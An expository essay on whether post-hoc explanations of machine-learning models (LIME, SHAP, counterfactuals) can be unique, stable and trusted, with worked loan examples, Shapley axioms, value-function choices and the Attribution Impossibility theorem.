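# Whether trusted explanations of AI models are stable and unique, and what explanation methods should provide

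## What explanation methods produce, and what "unique", "stable" and "trusted" mean

A machine-learning model is a function that a computer fits to past examples and people then apply to new cases, such as a loan application or a hospital scan. Explanation methods are procedures for telling people why a model gave a particular output. They matter most when the model is a black box. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin (2018) uses that term for a function that is too complicated for anyone to understand or that its owner keeps secret.

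People can avoid the problem by building an interpretable model, whose form is restricted so that they can follow its calculation, such as a short list of if-then rules or a points score they can add up by hand. Or they can leave the black box as it is and run a separate procedure on it after training, which yields a post-hoc explanation. The two are not always clearly separate. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, warn that "inherently interpretable" is only a claim until somebody has checked it. Their example is attention weights, the numbers that set how a language network mixes information from different words. Some researchers had taken those weights as a direct view of the network's reasoning, but later work cast doubt on that.

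Users of post-hoc methods commonly hope for explanations that are unique, stable and trusted. All three words are ambiguous, in ways that are easiest to see once you know what the methods compute.

### Three post-hoc methods

LIME and SHAP, probably the two best-known methods, produce feature attributions, which are scores for how much each input feature contributed to a single output.

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations). To explain how a model classified a document, LIME makes many copies of the document with random words missing and runs the model on each one. It then fits a linear model to the results, using a limited number of words and giving more weight to copies closer to the original. The linear model's coefficients are the explanation. The paper applied LIME to a classifier that distinguished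 newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism with 94% accuracy on test posts. The words with high scores included "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with religion. The linear model describes the original model only near one document, and no linear model will fit well if the original is strongly nonlinear even there.

*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations), which adapts a rule from game theory for dividing a payoff among players. A feature's score is the average change in the model's output when that feature's value is added, across every order in which the features can be added. Suppose a model's average output over past applicants is a 0.40 chance of repayment. If income is fixed at one applicant's value and savings are left open, the average becomes 0.60. With only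 her savings fixed it is 0.50, and with both fixed it is 0.90. Income therefore adds 0.20 if it comes first and 0.40 if it comes second, so its score is 0.30. Savings adds 0.10 or 0.30, so its score is 0.20. Adding both scores to the 0.40 average gives the model's output for this applicant, 0.90.

"Leaving savings open" involves a choice about how to fill in the missing value, because the model needs a value for every feature. The software uses values from a background dataset and averages the outputs. The exact calculation also requires a lot of computation. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) notes that it takes $2^{d-1}$ subsets per feature when there are $d$ features, which is more than 500,000 for 20 features. General-purpose SHAP software therefore works from samples.

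A counterfactual explanation has a different form: it states a change to the input that would have changed the output. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, give the example of an applicant who failed to get a loan on an income of £30,000 and would have got it on £45,000. To find such a statement, they search for an altered input $x'$ that minimises

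$$\lambda\,(f(x') - y')^2 + d(x, x')$$

where $f$ is the model, $y'$ is the output the person wanted and $d$ measures the distance from the real input $x$. The first term penalises missing the wanted output, and the second penalises large changes. The program raises $\lambda$ until the output is close enough to $y'$. Because a search like this can stop at a solution that is merely the best in its vicinity, Wachter and colleagues start it from several random points and keep the best result. They also suggest offering the various stopping points to the user as a set of alternatives.

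### Uniqueness

An explanation is unique if it is the only one that meets the stated criteria. Statisticians call the same property identifiability: the evidence and assumptions single out one answer. When several differing explanations meet the same criteria, there is explanation multiplicity. (Hwang and colleagues use that phrase more narrowly, for differences between repeated runs of the same procedure.)

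Whether an explanation is unique depends on the stated criteria, as one of the demonstrations by Wachter and colleagues shows. They trained a small neural network to predict law students' first-year grades from race, earlier grade-point average and score on the LSAT, the law school entrance exam. One student had a grade-point average of 3.7, an LSAT score of 48 and a better than average prediction. They looked for the closest counterfactual, meaning the closest inputs that would have made the prediction average. With ordinary squared distance as $d$, and race restricted to its two valid codes, the answer was an impossible grade-point average of −1.6 and an LSAT score of 45.9. When they scaled each feature by its spread in the data, the answer became 3.5 and 33.1. With a third distance, which favours changing few features, the grade-point average stayed at 3.7 and the LSAT score fell to 32.4.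 The network and the student were the same each time, so the closest counterfactual is undefined until someone chooses the distance, and even then there can be ties.

SHAP has the strongest claim to uniqueness of the three methods, since Lundberg and Lee prove that only one set of scores satisfies three properties they consider desirable. But the proof assumes a rule for handling absent features, and Hwang and colleagues point out that a different background dataset defines a different target. In the invented loan example, a background of wealthier applicants might raise the base value from 0.40 to 0.60, and the scores would then sum to 0.30 instead of 0.50. SHAP scores are therefore unique only after someone has chosen the rule and the background dataset.

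### Three kinds of stability

Stability means that an explanation changes little when something that should not matter changes. Subhash, Chen and colleagues (2022) found in *What Makes a Good Explanation?* that the same property is called robustness in one paper and stability or even fidelity in another. It helps to say each time whether the run, the input or the model changed.

One kind of stability is whether an explainer gives the same result when the user runs it again on the same model and input. In an example from Hwang and colleagues, a credit model classifies an applicant, Alice, as a bad risk. One SHAP run ranks her credit amount, existing credit lines and loan duration highest, while a second ranks her savings, checking account and credit history highest. The runs differ only in their random samples. *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability* (Conti, Parafita and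 Brando, 2026) describes one way to measure this kind of stability, which is to run the explainer many times, estimate the spread of each feature's score, and find the largest $k$ for which the scores of the top $k$ features stay clearly apart. For example, a ranking may be dependable for its first two places and arbitrary after that.

Small changes of input call for a different measure. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*, proposed one based on Lipschitz continuity, a mathematical limit on how fast a function can change. Write $e(x)$ for the list of scores that explains input $x$. The local Lipschitz measure is the largest ratio of change in explanation to change in input, over all inputs $x'$ within some chosen radius:

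$$L(x) = \max_{x' \text{ near } x} \frac{\|e(x) - e(x')\|}{\|x - x'\|}$$

Suppose an applicant has an income of 3.0 and debts of 1.0, both in tens of thousands of pounds, and the explanation gives these features scores of 0.5 and 0.2. A neighbour with an income of 3.1 and the same debts gets scores of 0.2 and 0.6. The scores differ by 0.3 and 0.4, so the explanations are $\sqrt{0.09 + 0.16} = 0.5$ apart. The inputs are 0.1 apart, so the ratio is 0.5/0.1 = 5. A second neighbour, with an income of 3.0, debts of 1.2 and scores of 0.5 and 0.3, gives a ratio of 0.1/0.2 = 0.5. If there are no other neighbours, $L(x)$ is the larger ratio, 5.

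We can't tell from the number alone whether 5 is large, because the ratio depends on the units of the inputs. Entering income in pounds reduces the first ratio to 0.0005, even though the applicants and the explanations are the same. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola accept that no value is ideal for every purpose, and they use the measure only to compare methods.

The result depends on the explanation method as well as the model. For a linear model $f(x) = w \cdot x$, an explainer that reports the gradient returns the same weights $w$ for every input, so $L$ is zero everywhere. *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?* (2026), which measures average drift under random noise instead of the worst case, gives this as its example of perfect stability. SHAP gives a different result for the same model. If the features are independent, the score of feature $j$ is its weight times the difference between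 its value and its average, so the score changes with the value, and $L$ is the largest absolute weight. The model is the same in both cases, so the difference in $L$ comes from the method. This supports the position in *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model Method Pair* (2026) that a claim of stability means little unless it specifies the method.

The third kind of stability concerns retrained models. Training usually involves chance, for instance in the network's starting values or the order of the examples, and two training runs can end in models that are equally accurate and compute different things. The statistician Leo Breiman called the existence of many good models the Rashomon effect, after Akira Kurosawa's film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of one event. The Rashomon set makes the idea exact. *On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models* (2019)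 defines it relative to a dataset, a class of models $F$, a measure of error $\hat{L}$ and a margin $\theta$:

$$\{\, f \in F : \hat{L}(f) \le \hat{L}(\hat{f}) + \theta \,\}$$

Here $\hat{f}$ is the model in the class with the lowest error on the data. In *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* (2023), $\theta = 0.01$ means staying within 1% of the best model's accuracy. If the best model errs on 20% of cases, the set contains every model in the class that errs on at most 21%. The set can be large, and *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (2025) attributes this to noise in the world, which makes many models look about equally good.

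An explanation can be stable in the first two senses and fail in this one. If two features always have the same value, linear models with weights (2, 0), (0, 2) and (1, 1) make identical predictions on every case. Each model's gradient explanation is the same on every run and for every input, but the three explanations differ on which feature matters.

### Faithfulness

A new explanation for a retrained model is a fault only if the model's calculation stayed the same. Faithfulness is how closely an explanation matches what the model computes. Jacovi and Goldberg distinguish it from plausibility, which is how convincing people find the explanation. They also argue for treating faithfulness as a matter of degree, because every explanation approximates the model's reasoning and so loses some of it.

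Reproducing a model's predictions does not make an explanation faithful. Rudin's example is a model that predicts re-arrest from age and criminal history. Both are correlated with race in her datasets, so a second model could imitate the predictions fairly well and report that someone is high-risk because they are black, although race never enters the original calculation. (Rudin would prefer to call such things summaries of predictions rather than explanations.)

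A stable explanation can still be wrong. Laugel, Lesot and colleagues (2019) observe in *Issues with post-hoc counterfactual explanations* that an explainer that returned the same explanation for every input would score perfectly on the Lipschitz measure, however wrong the explanation was. It would also pass the other two tests, because its output would not change with a new run or a new model.

Repeated SHAP runs agree much better when users replace the background dataset with a handful of cluster averages, a shortcut known as K-Means. Hwang and colleagues compared such explanations with a reference that used the full background. For a decision tree trained on consumer credit data, the top three features differed from the reference by more than the study's threshold in 89% of comparisons. The figure was 6% with randomly drawn background rows, which give less stable explanations from run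 to run. They note that the compressed background defines a different target, so the difference is not simply error, but a user who wanted the original target would still be worse off with the more stable method.

An explanation may also change sharply because the model does. Agarwal, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Stability for Attribution-based Explanations*, show a small network that assigns nearby inputs to the same class through quite different internal representations, and argue that the explanations for those inputs should differ. How much of this variation to show probably depends on the explanation's purpose. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola suggest that someone debugging a model wants to see every influence on the output, including erratic ones. Someone using the model to learn about the world needs explanations that are perhaps even steadier than the model.

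### Trust, reliance and warranted trust

Trust concerns the people who use models and explanations, and studies measure it in ways that are not interchangeable. *Trust, distrust, and appropriate reliance in (X)AI* (Visser, Peters and colleagues, 2023) describes trust as an attitude and reliance as a decision or action that takes the system's output into account. Researchers usually measure trust with a questionnaire, and they can measure reliance by counting how often people follow the system's advice. The two measures can easily disagree. For example, a radiologist may rate a system highly and still overrule it, or dislike it and follow its advice because patients are waiting.

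Neither measure alone shows whether the user is right to trust the system. People can rely on a system when it is wrong, which Visser and colleagues call overtrust, or ignore it when it is right, which they call disuse. In *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues (2020) define trust as warranted if the system's trustworthiness causes it. If users trust a model because of its polished interface, their trust is unwarranted, even if the model is trustworthy.

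This definition suggests measuring users' trust, secretly making the model better or worse, and then measuring trust again. If users rate their trust at 6 out of 7, and still rate it 6 after the experimenters cut the model's accuracy from 90% to 60% and the users work with it for another week, their trust does not depend on accuracy. The same design would work for explanations, with the experimenters replacing faithful explanations with unfaithful ones.

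An explanation can also be trusted and still lower trust in the model. People who saw that the newsgroup classifier relied on "Posting" and "Host" had good reason to believe the explanation and stop trusting the classifier. That result would count as a failure in a study that scored explanations by how much they raised trust in the model. According to Visser and colleagues, studies of whether explanations increase trust have had mixed results, and one possible reason is that explanations sometimes expose problems that users would otherwise have missed.

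## The argument that a unique explanation is stable and so earns trust

People who want explanations to be unique usually want it for the sake of something else. Spelled out, the reasoning has four premises:

1. Only one explanation of a given output meets the stated criteria.
2. An explainer that meets the criteria therefore returns the same explanation when someone asks again, or asks about a slightly different case.
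3. Users who keep getting the same explanation can check it and act on it.
4. Users who can do that come to trust the explanation, and are right to.

Different writers hold different parts of this, often while doubting the others.

### Why people expect a single explanation

The first premise, that a unique explanation exists, often goes unstated. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) examine mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to recover the algorithm a neural network has learned from its internal workings. They argue that researchers in this field assume there is only one such algorithm, and they trace the assumption partly to psychology. People prefer a coherent account that ties separate observations together. They also want what psychologists call cognitive closure, a definite answer that settles the matter, which several conflicting explanations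 don't provide. These preferences explain why uniqueness is appealing, but they aren't evidence that unique explanations exist, and Méloux and colleagues found many rival explanations of the small networks they searched.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, defend uniqueness outright. They hold that a trained network contains an "ur-explanation", an idealised account of its behaviour in terms of the structures it has learned. Their case borrows the no-miracles argument from the philosophy of science, which says that a theory that keeps making accurate new predictions is probably close to the truth, because otherwise its success would be a miracle. They argue that a researcher's explanation that correctly predicts what happens in each layer of the network is likewise probably close to the ur-explanation. This is a fair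 reason to think that a successful explanation describes something real in the network, but a much weaker reason to think that only one explanation could succeed. Ayonrinde and Jaburi assert uniqueness at the end of the argument without arguing for it separately.

They also accept that the best explanation for a person depends on that person's concepts and aims. So even on their view, only the network's computation is unique, and a user may receive any of several explanations of it.

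The complete record of a network's calculation is always available as an explanation of its output, and it is clearly unique. Ayonrinde and Jaburi say it is rarely a good explanation, since it is far too long to enlighten anyone. Whoever shortens it has to decide what to leave out. *How can we trust opaque systems?* (Schuster and Boge, 2025) cites a proposal by Søgaard to minimise a weighted sum of the explanation's size and its discrepancy from the model. The result might be "income was too low" if size is weighted heavily, or a rule with six conditions if it is weighted less. Each could be the only best explanation for its weight, but the model does not determine the weight. Schuster and Boge say the right level of detail depends on context.

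### Why people want explanations to agree

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola give two reasons for wanting similar inputs to get similar explanations. The first is that an explanation valid around a point should stay roughly constant near it. The second is that people sometimes use a simple explanation in place of the model to predict nearby cases, which works only if the explanation still holds there.

Other writers argue from how users might react. Laugel and colleagues describe three neighbouring cases with very different counterfactual explanations, and suggest that a user who cannot understand the differences may lose trust in the explainer. Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, make a similar point about explanations that change when the input varies slightly. According to *Robustness and Usefulness in AI Explanation Methods* (2022), people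 expect the important factors to be similar in nearby cases. These claims about users are plausible, but the papers offer them as motivation and do not test them.

Hancox-Li (2020), in *Robustness in Machine Learning Explanations*, gives an argument that does not depend on how users react. Here an explanation is robust if several methods or models that are at least partly independent all produce it. The idea goes back to the biologist Richard Levins, who studied simplified models of populations. If models with different simplifying assumptions lead to the same result, the result does not depend on the assumptions that differ, and we have better grounds for thinking it reflects something real.

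Agreement between mediocre methods can be better evidence than the output of one fairly good method. Suppose a method has three steps, each with an independent 10% chance of going wrong. The chance that at least one goes wrong is $1 - 0.9^3$, or about 27%. If three independent methods each have a 27% chance of being wrong, the chance that all three are wrong is $0.27^3$, or about 2%.

The 2% figure applies only if the methods are independent. LIME and SHAP, for instance, both run the model on altered inputs, so both can go wrong together if the model behaves oddly on those inputs. Schuster and Boge, who also want different methods to agree, accept that every method may give the same wrong explanation.

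Hancox-Li thinks robustness matters for some purposes but not others. Someone who only wants to know how one model reached its output can ignore what other models would have done. Robustness matters when the explanation is meant to reveal a pattern in the world, as when doctors use a model to suggest hypotheses or engineers use one version to improve the next. It also matters when people take an explanation as a justification. An applicant who learns that a lender refused her because of her repayment history will probably assume that repayment history really predicts repayment.

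This supports the four premises less than it may seem to. Agreement is evidence because the methods could have disagreed. A programmer can make an explainer return the same answer every time by fixing its random seed, the number that determines its random choices, but we learn nothing new from the repetition. Hancox-Li also objects to presenting one explanation as *the* explanation when perhaps a hundred others would have served as well, and would rather summarize for people how the explanations vary.

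### A unique explanation can be unstable

Suppose a lender approves a loan if the applicant's income is at least 50 or her debt is at most 10, both in thousands of pounds. Two applicants each have an income of 45, but one has a debt of 15.1 and the other a debt of 14.9. The lender refuses both, and explains each refusal by giving the smallest change that would have led to approval.

The first applicant needs £5,000 more in income or £5,100 less in debt, so the lender tells her to raise her income by £5,000. The second needs £5,000 more in income or £4,900 less in debt, so the lender tells him to cut his debt by £4,900. Changing both features never helps, because either change is enough by itself. Each applicant therefore has exactly one closest counterfactual, yet a £200 difference in debt switches the advice from income to debt.

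The Lipschitz measure quantifies this instability by dividing the change in explanation by the change in input. The two explanations, written as changes to income and debt, are (5, 0) and (0, −4.9), which are about 7.0 apart. The inputs are 0.2 apart, so the ratio is about 35. For debts of 15.001 and 14.999, the ratio is about 3,500, and it grows without limit as the two debts get closer to 15.

The lender could make the advice stable by telling both applicants to raise their income by 5. That would work for both, and it is only 0.1 more than the smallest change the second applicant could make. But a criterion that allows changes slightly larger than the smallest will often allow more than one change, so the lender would give up uniqueness to get stability.

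The explainer in this example correctly reports that the nearest way to approval is different for the two applicants. *ExSum* (2022) describes a similar case, in which a decision tree sends an input of 2.99 down one branch and an input of 3.01 down another. The branches may use entirely different features, so a correct explainer should give different explanations. *ExSum* concludes that robustness generally conflicts with correctness, but still counts robustness as desirable because people find it hard to see general patterns in erratic behaviour. Laugel and colleagues likewise point out that two of their three neighbouring cases differ because they lie near different parts of the model's decision boundary. They think stability still lacks a proper definition, since it is unclear when a variation comes from the explainer rather than the model.

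A unique explanation is stable across repeated runs on the same input if the explainer finds it. SHAP software that uses random samples can miss it by a different amount each time. Uniqueness does nothing to keep the explanation stable when the model is retrained, because even a perfectly faithful explanation describes one arbitrary member of the Rashomon set, according to *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026).

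### A stable explanation can be worthless

The extreme case is an explainer that never changes its answer. Suppose the lender tells every rejected applicant that she was rejected because her credit history is too short. This explanation is false, because the lender's rule does not use credit history.

Yeh and colleagues guard against this by using two measures. Sensitivity is the largest amount an explanation changes when the input moves within a small radius, and a constant explanation minimises it. So they pair it with a measure of unfaithfulness, which they call infidelity:

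$$\mathbb{E}_I\left[\left(I \cdot \Phi(x) - \big(f(x) - f(x - I)\big)\right)^2\right]$$

Here $\Phi(x)$ is the list of feature scores and $I$ is a random change to the input. The first term is the change in output that the scores predict, and the second is the actual change. For example, if a model computes 2 × income − debt, lowering income by 1 lowers the output by 2. The scores (2, −1) predict this exactly, so the squared error is 0. An explainer that always returns (0, −1) predicts no change, so the squared error is 4. Neither explanation changes with the input, so both have a sensitivity of zero, but their infidelity differs.

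The two goals do not always conflict. Replacing an explanation with a weighted average of the explanations for nearby inputs can make it more stable, and Yeh and colleagues show that moderate averaging can lower infidelity as well as sensitivity. Subhash and colleagues warn that averaging over a region can also reduce faithfulness drastically. Averaging would do harm in the loan example, although the explanations there are counterfactuals, not feature scores. The average of "raise income by 5" and "cut debt by 4.9" is to raise income by 2.5 and cut debt by 2.45. An applicant with an income of 45 and a debt of 15 who did this would have an income of 47.5 and a debt of 12.55, and the lender would refuse her again.

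Schuster and Boge rule out the constant explainer by requiring a method to give similar explanations for similar cases and different explanations for clearly different ones, though they allow that some different cases deserve the same explanation. Real methods have failed the second condition. They cite a study of saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that supposedly mattered to a network. Most of the methods it tested produced strikingly similar maps for trained networks and for networks with random weights.

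An explainer can pass both tests and still be wrong. One that swapped the labels on income and debt would vary smoothly and distinguish between cases, but it would be wrong about nearly all of them. Applying the tests to whole models also raises a problem. Schuster and Boge suggest judging the similarity of two models mainly by their outputs. By that standard, the earlier linear models with weights (2, 0) and (0, 2) count as the same, so a method would have to explain them alike even though they use different features. Schuster and Boge allow that comparisons may sometimes need to take architecture into account, but these two models have the same architecture.

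### Trust without warrant

Applicants might well trust the lender's false story about credit history, because they cannot see the rule and would find that the story never varied if they compared notes. Whether they could learn the truth depends on the form of the explanation. Someone with access to the model can test a counterfactual by submitting the altered application. Feature scores are harder to check, because there is usually no known correct answer to compare them with. Schuster and Boge call this the ground-truth problem.

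The claim that explaining a system makes people trust it is called the explainability-trust hypothesis. Visser and colleagues complain that studies built around it focus on helping users recognise correct predictions and neglect helping them recognise wrong ones. Such a study could support the first half of the fourth premise, that users come to trust the explanation, but it would not test the second half.

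Hancox-Li describes how trust could be misplaced even when explanations are faithful. An organisation with several equally accurate models may pick the one whose explanation people will find most acceptable, such as an explanation that gives race very little importance. That explanation may be accurate, stable and the only correct one for that model, but users trust it partly because of a selection they know nothing about.

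*Why do explanations fail?* (Bove, Laugel and colleagues, 2024) reviews the literature and gives a broader list of failures, separating those of the machine-learning system from those in how users interpret it. The first four rows of the table are system failures and the last three are interpretation failures. Uniqueness would prevent only some of the failures in the table.

| Failure | What happens | Would uniqueness prevent it? |
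|---|---|---|
| Misleading | The prediction is wrong or the explanation is unfaithful | No |
| Competing | Parts of one explanation, or several explanations offered together, contradict each other | Only where the user gets a set of explanations |
| Unstable | One explainer gives different explanations for cases that seem alike | Only for exact repeats of the same request |
| Incompatible | Different explainers disagree | Only if they all use the same criteria |
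| Mismatched | The user needs another form of explanation | No |
| Counterintuitive | The explanation contradicts what an expert knows | No |
| Biased inference | The user misreads a sound explanation, for example by finding a longer one more plausible | No |

Bove and colleagues do not always count these as faults. A counterintuitive explanation may expose an error in the model, and disagreement between explainers can be a reason to audit it. They are surprised that some researchers have responded to disagreement by training models on which LIME and SHAP agree, since an explainer is meant to inform people about the model they have.

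### Pluralism and the pragmatic view

Explanatory pluralists reject the first premise because they hold that one phenomenon can have several good explanations. Schuster and Boge, who call their position strongly pluralist, give the example of a rainbow. One explanation derives it from the laws of optics and the state of the atmosphere, while another follows sunlight as it enters raindrops and bends. *The What, the Why, and the How of Artificial Explanations* (2018) goes further. Asked why a car is red, one person might mention somebody's favourite colour and another the wavelengths of light. The paper counts both as explanations and does not require any account of how they are related. It concludes that no single answer from an automated system is guaranteed to explain the matter to everyone.

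On the pragmatic view, the choice between explanations also depends on whether they serve their purpose. This view owes much to the philosopher Bas van Fraassen, who held that an explanation relates a theory, a fact and a context. *Explanation from Specification* (2020) summarises his theory as saying that explanations answer contrastive questions, such as why the lender refused this applicant when it approved her neighbour. If she asks instead why it refused her this year after approving her last year, a different answer may be right.

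Buchholz (2022), in *A Means-End Account of Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, turns this into a procedure for choosing a method. One specifies what needs explaining, to whom and why, and then adopts a method that serves those ends. More than one method may do so. In one of his examples, Anne believes that a lender refused her because her salary is too low, but in fact two digits of her salary were transposed in her application. A counterfactual explanation that she needed a higher salary might describe the model correctly, since the recorded salary was too low, but it would not correct her false belief.

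It is unclear whose purpose counts. If a lender wants applicants to go away quietly, the false story about credit history serves its purpose. Buchholz can reply that the purpose is to improve what the person receiving the explanation believes or understands. That seems right, but it brings back the demand for truth that "whatever works" appeared to drop. It is also an open question again whether only one explanation serves a precise purpose, such as finding the easiest way to get a loan.

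*All Explanations are Wrong, But Many Are Useful* (2026) tries to allow for many explanations while requiring each to be faithful as well as useful. It defines a set of explanations that are all close to the true one and that all lead to a nearly optimal model when added to its inputs. This definition assumes there is a true explanation to measure distance from, which Schuster and Boge say is usually missing.

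### When two explanations conflict

Much of the disagreement over uniqueness goes away once it is clear which question each explanation answers. For example, an applicant who was refused could use two explanations, both of them true. One is the reason the rule refused her ("Your income was under 50 and your debt was over 10"), and the other is the smallest change that would have reversed the decision ("Raise your income by 5").

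Méloux and colleagues call two explanations "incompatible" only if they have the same goal and simplify the model in the same way, but describe different computations or place the same computation in different parts of the network. Suppose one researcher says the lender's program checks income first and looks at debt only if income is too low, while another says it always checks both and combines the results. The two accounts predict the same decision for every applicant, but at most one correctly describes the program.

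Bove and colleagues use the same word for any conflict between explainers, including many that Méloux and colleagues would not count. LIME and SHAP are based on different assumptions, so their scores can differ even when both are faithful. Schuster and Boge therefore compare only methods that share a goal.

Pluralism about different questions does not resolve the conflict between the two researchers, because they are answering the same question. A pragmatist can still say that the conflict is harmless as long as both accounts predict the decisions. Méloux and colleagues point to a similar case in classical mechanics, where the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations posit different underlying entities but make identical predictions. But people also use explanations to change things, and then it can matter which account is correct. If an engineer removes the debt check for applicants with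 high incomes to save time, the first account implies that this saves nothing, because the program never ran the check for them. The second account implies that it does save time.

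## Theorems on when a unique and stable explanation exists

The best mathematical case for a unique explanation comes from the game-theory rule behind SHAP. Lloyd Shapley, who devised the rule in the early 1950s, showed that only one way of dividing a game's payoff among its players meets a few plausible conditions.

### Why the Shapley axioms leave one answer

Let $N$ be the set of all $n$ features. Suppose someone has already fixed a number $v(S)$ for every subset $S$ of them, representing the model's output when only the features in $S$ are known. The Shapley score of feature $i$ is

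$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big(v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big)$$

The bracket on the right is what feature $i$ adds to the features in $S$. The fraction is the share of all possible orders in which exactly the features in $S$ come before $i$.

Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, list the standard conditions, or axioms, behind the formula:

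- Efficiency: the scores add up to $v(N) - v(\emptyset)$, the gap between the actual output and the output with nothing known.
- Symmetry: two features that add the same amount to every subset get the same score.
- Dummy: a feature that adds nothing to any subset gets zero.
- Linearity: if one value function is the sum of two others, its scores are the sums of their scores.

The invented loan applicant shows why only one set of scores satisfies these four axioms. Knowing her income raised the output by 0.20, knowing her savings raised it by 0.10, and knowing both raised it by 0.50. We can split the 0.50 into three pieces: 0.20 that needs only income, 0.10 that needs only savings, and 0.20 that appears only when both are known. Savings is a dummy in the first piece, so income gets all of it, and savings gets all of the second piece for the same reason. The two features play the same part in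 the third piece, so each gets 0.10. Linearity lets us add the pieces, which gives income 0.30 and savings 0.20. The same argument works for any number of features, although some of the pieces may be negative.

Lundberg and Lee used a different set of axioms, due to the economist Peyton Young. His version replaces dummy and linearity with one condition: if a feature adds at least as much to every subset in one model as in another, its score in the first model must be at least as high. They also dropped symmetry, mistakenly believing that it followed from the other axioms. Van Batenburg (2025), in *Mathematically rigorous proofs for Shapley explanations*, gives a counterexample in which $v$ is 0 with neither feature, 1 with either one alone and 3 with both. A rule that always adds the second feature first gives it 1 and gives the first feature 2. This rule meets all three of Lundberg and Lee's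 conditions but treats two identical features differently. The Shapley scores are 1.5 each. Sundararajan and Najmi had already found a similar counterexample. Van Batenburg restores symmetry, tightens some definitions and proves that the Shapley scores are then unique.

So a fixed $v$ has exactly one set of scores, although Hwang and colleagues note that the usual software only estimates it from samples.

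### The value of a subset is a choice

Defining $v(S)$ requires choosing what replaces the missing features. *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) shows how much this choice matters with a small example. The model $f = x_1$ ignores $x_2$. In the data, $x_2$ always equals $x_1$, and both are 0 or 1 with equal probability. We want to explain the output at (1, 1).

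One option is to draw the missing feature's value from the data without regard to the known feature. The other is to condition on the known feature, averaging only over cases that share its value.

| Known features | $v$, filling in independently | $v$, conditioning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| $x_1$ | 1 | 1 |
| $x_2$ | 0.5 | 1 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |
| **Scores for ($x_1$, $x_2$)** | **(0.5, 0)** | **(0.25, 0.25)** |

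The columns differ only when $x_2$ alone is known. Conditioning on $x_2$ then implies that $x_1$ is also 1, so $x_2$ gets credit for information that the model takes from $x_1$.

Lundberg and Lee had proposed conditioning and treated independent filling as an approximation to it. Janzing and colleagues think independent filling is right, because a computer's inputs cause its output, however the features are related in the outside world, and changing the input $x_2$ would not change the output. They worry that people will make the software condition more accurately, believing that this improves it.

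But independent filling runs the model on inputs such as (1, 0) that never occur. A second model, $f = x_1 x_2$, agrees with the first on every case that can occur, yet independent filling gives it scores of (0.25, 0.25) instead of (0.5, 0). Conditioning gives (0.25, 0.25) for both models. An auditor who wants to know whether a lender's formula uses a forbidden feature should probably fill in independently. Someone who only cares how the model behaves on real applicants has a reason to condition.

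*Causal Shapley Values* (2020) offers a third choice, which counts a feature's effects on other features as well as its direct effect on the output. If $x_1$ causes $x_2$ in the world, the scores for the first model are (0.5, 0), because setting $x_2$ changes nothing else. If $x_2$ causes $x_1$, they are (0.25, 0.25). The model and the data are the same in both cases, so we can't tell from them which scores are right.

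The problem also occurs outside toy examples. Sundararajan and Najmi trained a linear model to predict diabetes progression from ten features. The model used only three, but conditioning still gave the other seven non-zero scores. Conditioning on raw data also fails when no two patients share a value. The first feature in any order then identifies the patient and gets all the credit, so every feature gets the same score after averaging over orders. Treating nearby values as equal helps, but someone has to choose how close the values must be.

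They prefer to fill in missing features from one chosen reference case, which they call Baseline Shapley, and they prove that it is the only method satisfying a longer list of axioms. But Integrated Gradients, which adds up the model's gradients along a straight line from the reference case to the real input, is the only method satisfying a slightly different list. For $f = (x_1 + x_2)^3$, explained at (5, 1) with (0, 0) as the reference, the output is 216. Baseline Shapley splits it into 170 and 46, and Integrated Gradients into 180 and 36. The second split has the same 5:1 ratio as the inputs, because one of the axioms for Integrated Gradients requires proportional scores when the model depends only on the features' sum.

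Sundararajan and Najmi conclude that having so many versions makes the original uniqueness result meaningless. That seems a little harsh, since two people who accept the axioms and agree on $v$ must still agree on the scores. But the theorem doesn't determine which $v$ they should use.

They might also want something other than an average, such as a minimal sufficient subset, which is a set of features just large enough to guarantee the output. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks* (2020) contrasts these subsets with Shapley scores and argues that the two are equally valid, even for a trivial model. Minimal sufficient subsets need not be unique either. If a model outputs 1 when either of two features is 1, then at (1, 1) each feature is a minimal sufficient subset by itself.

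### Interchangeable features and the Attribution Impossibility

A model's scores can be unique and still change when someone retrains it. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, prove that no ranking of features can avoid this without giving something up. They rank features by overall importance in a model, for example by average absolute SHAP score over many cases, and define three properties:

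- A ranking is faithful to a model if it puts one feature above another whenever the model gives the first more importance.
- It is stable if the same ranking applies to every retrained model.
- It is complete if it decides every pair of features, without ties.

Caraker and colleagues assume that the features are collinear, meaning strongly correlated, and that for any two features in a correlated group, one is more important in some good models and the other is more important in others. The proof is short. A complete ranking puts one of the two features above the other, and a stable ranking keeps that order for every model. Some good model gives the lower-ranked feature more importance, so the ranking is not faithful to that model. They also checked the proof with Lean, a program that verifies mathematics.

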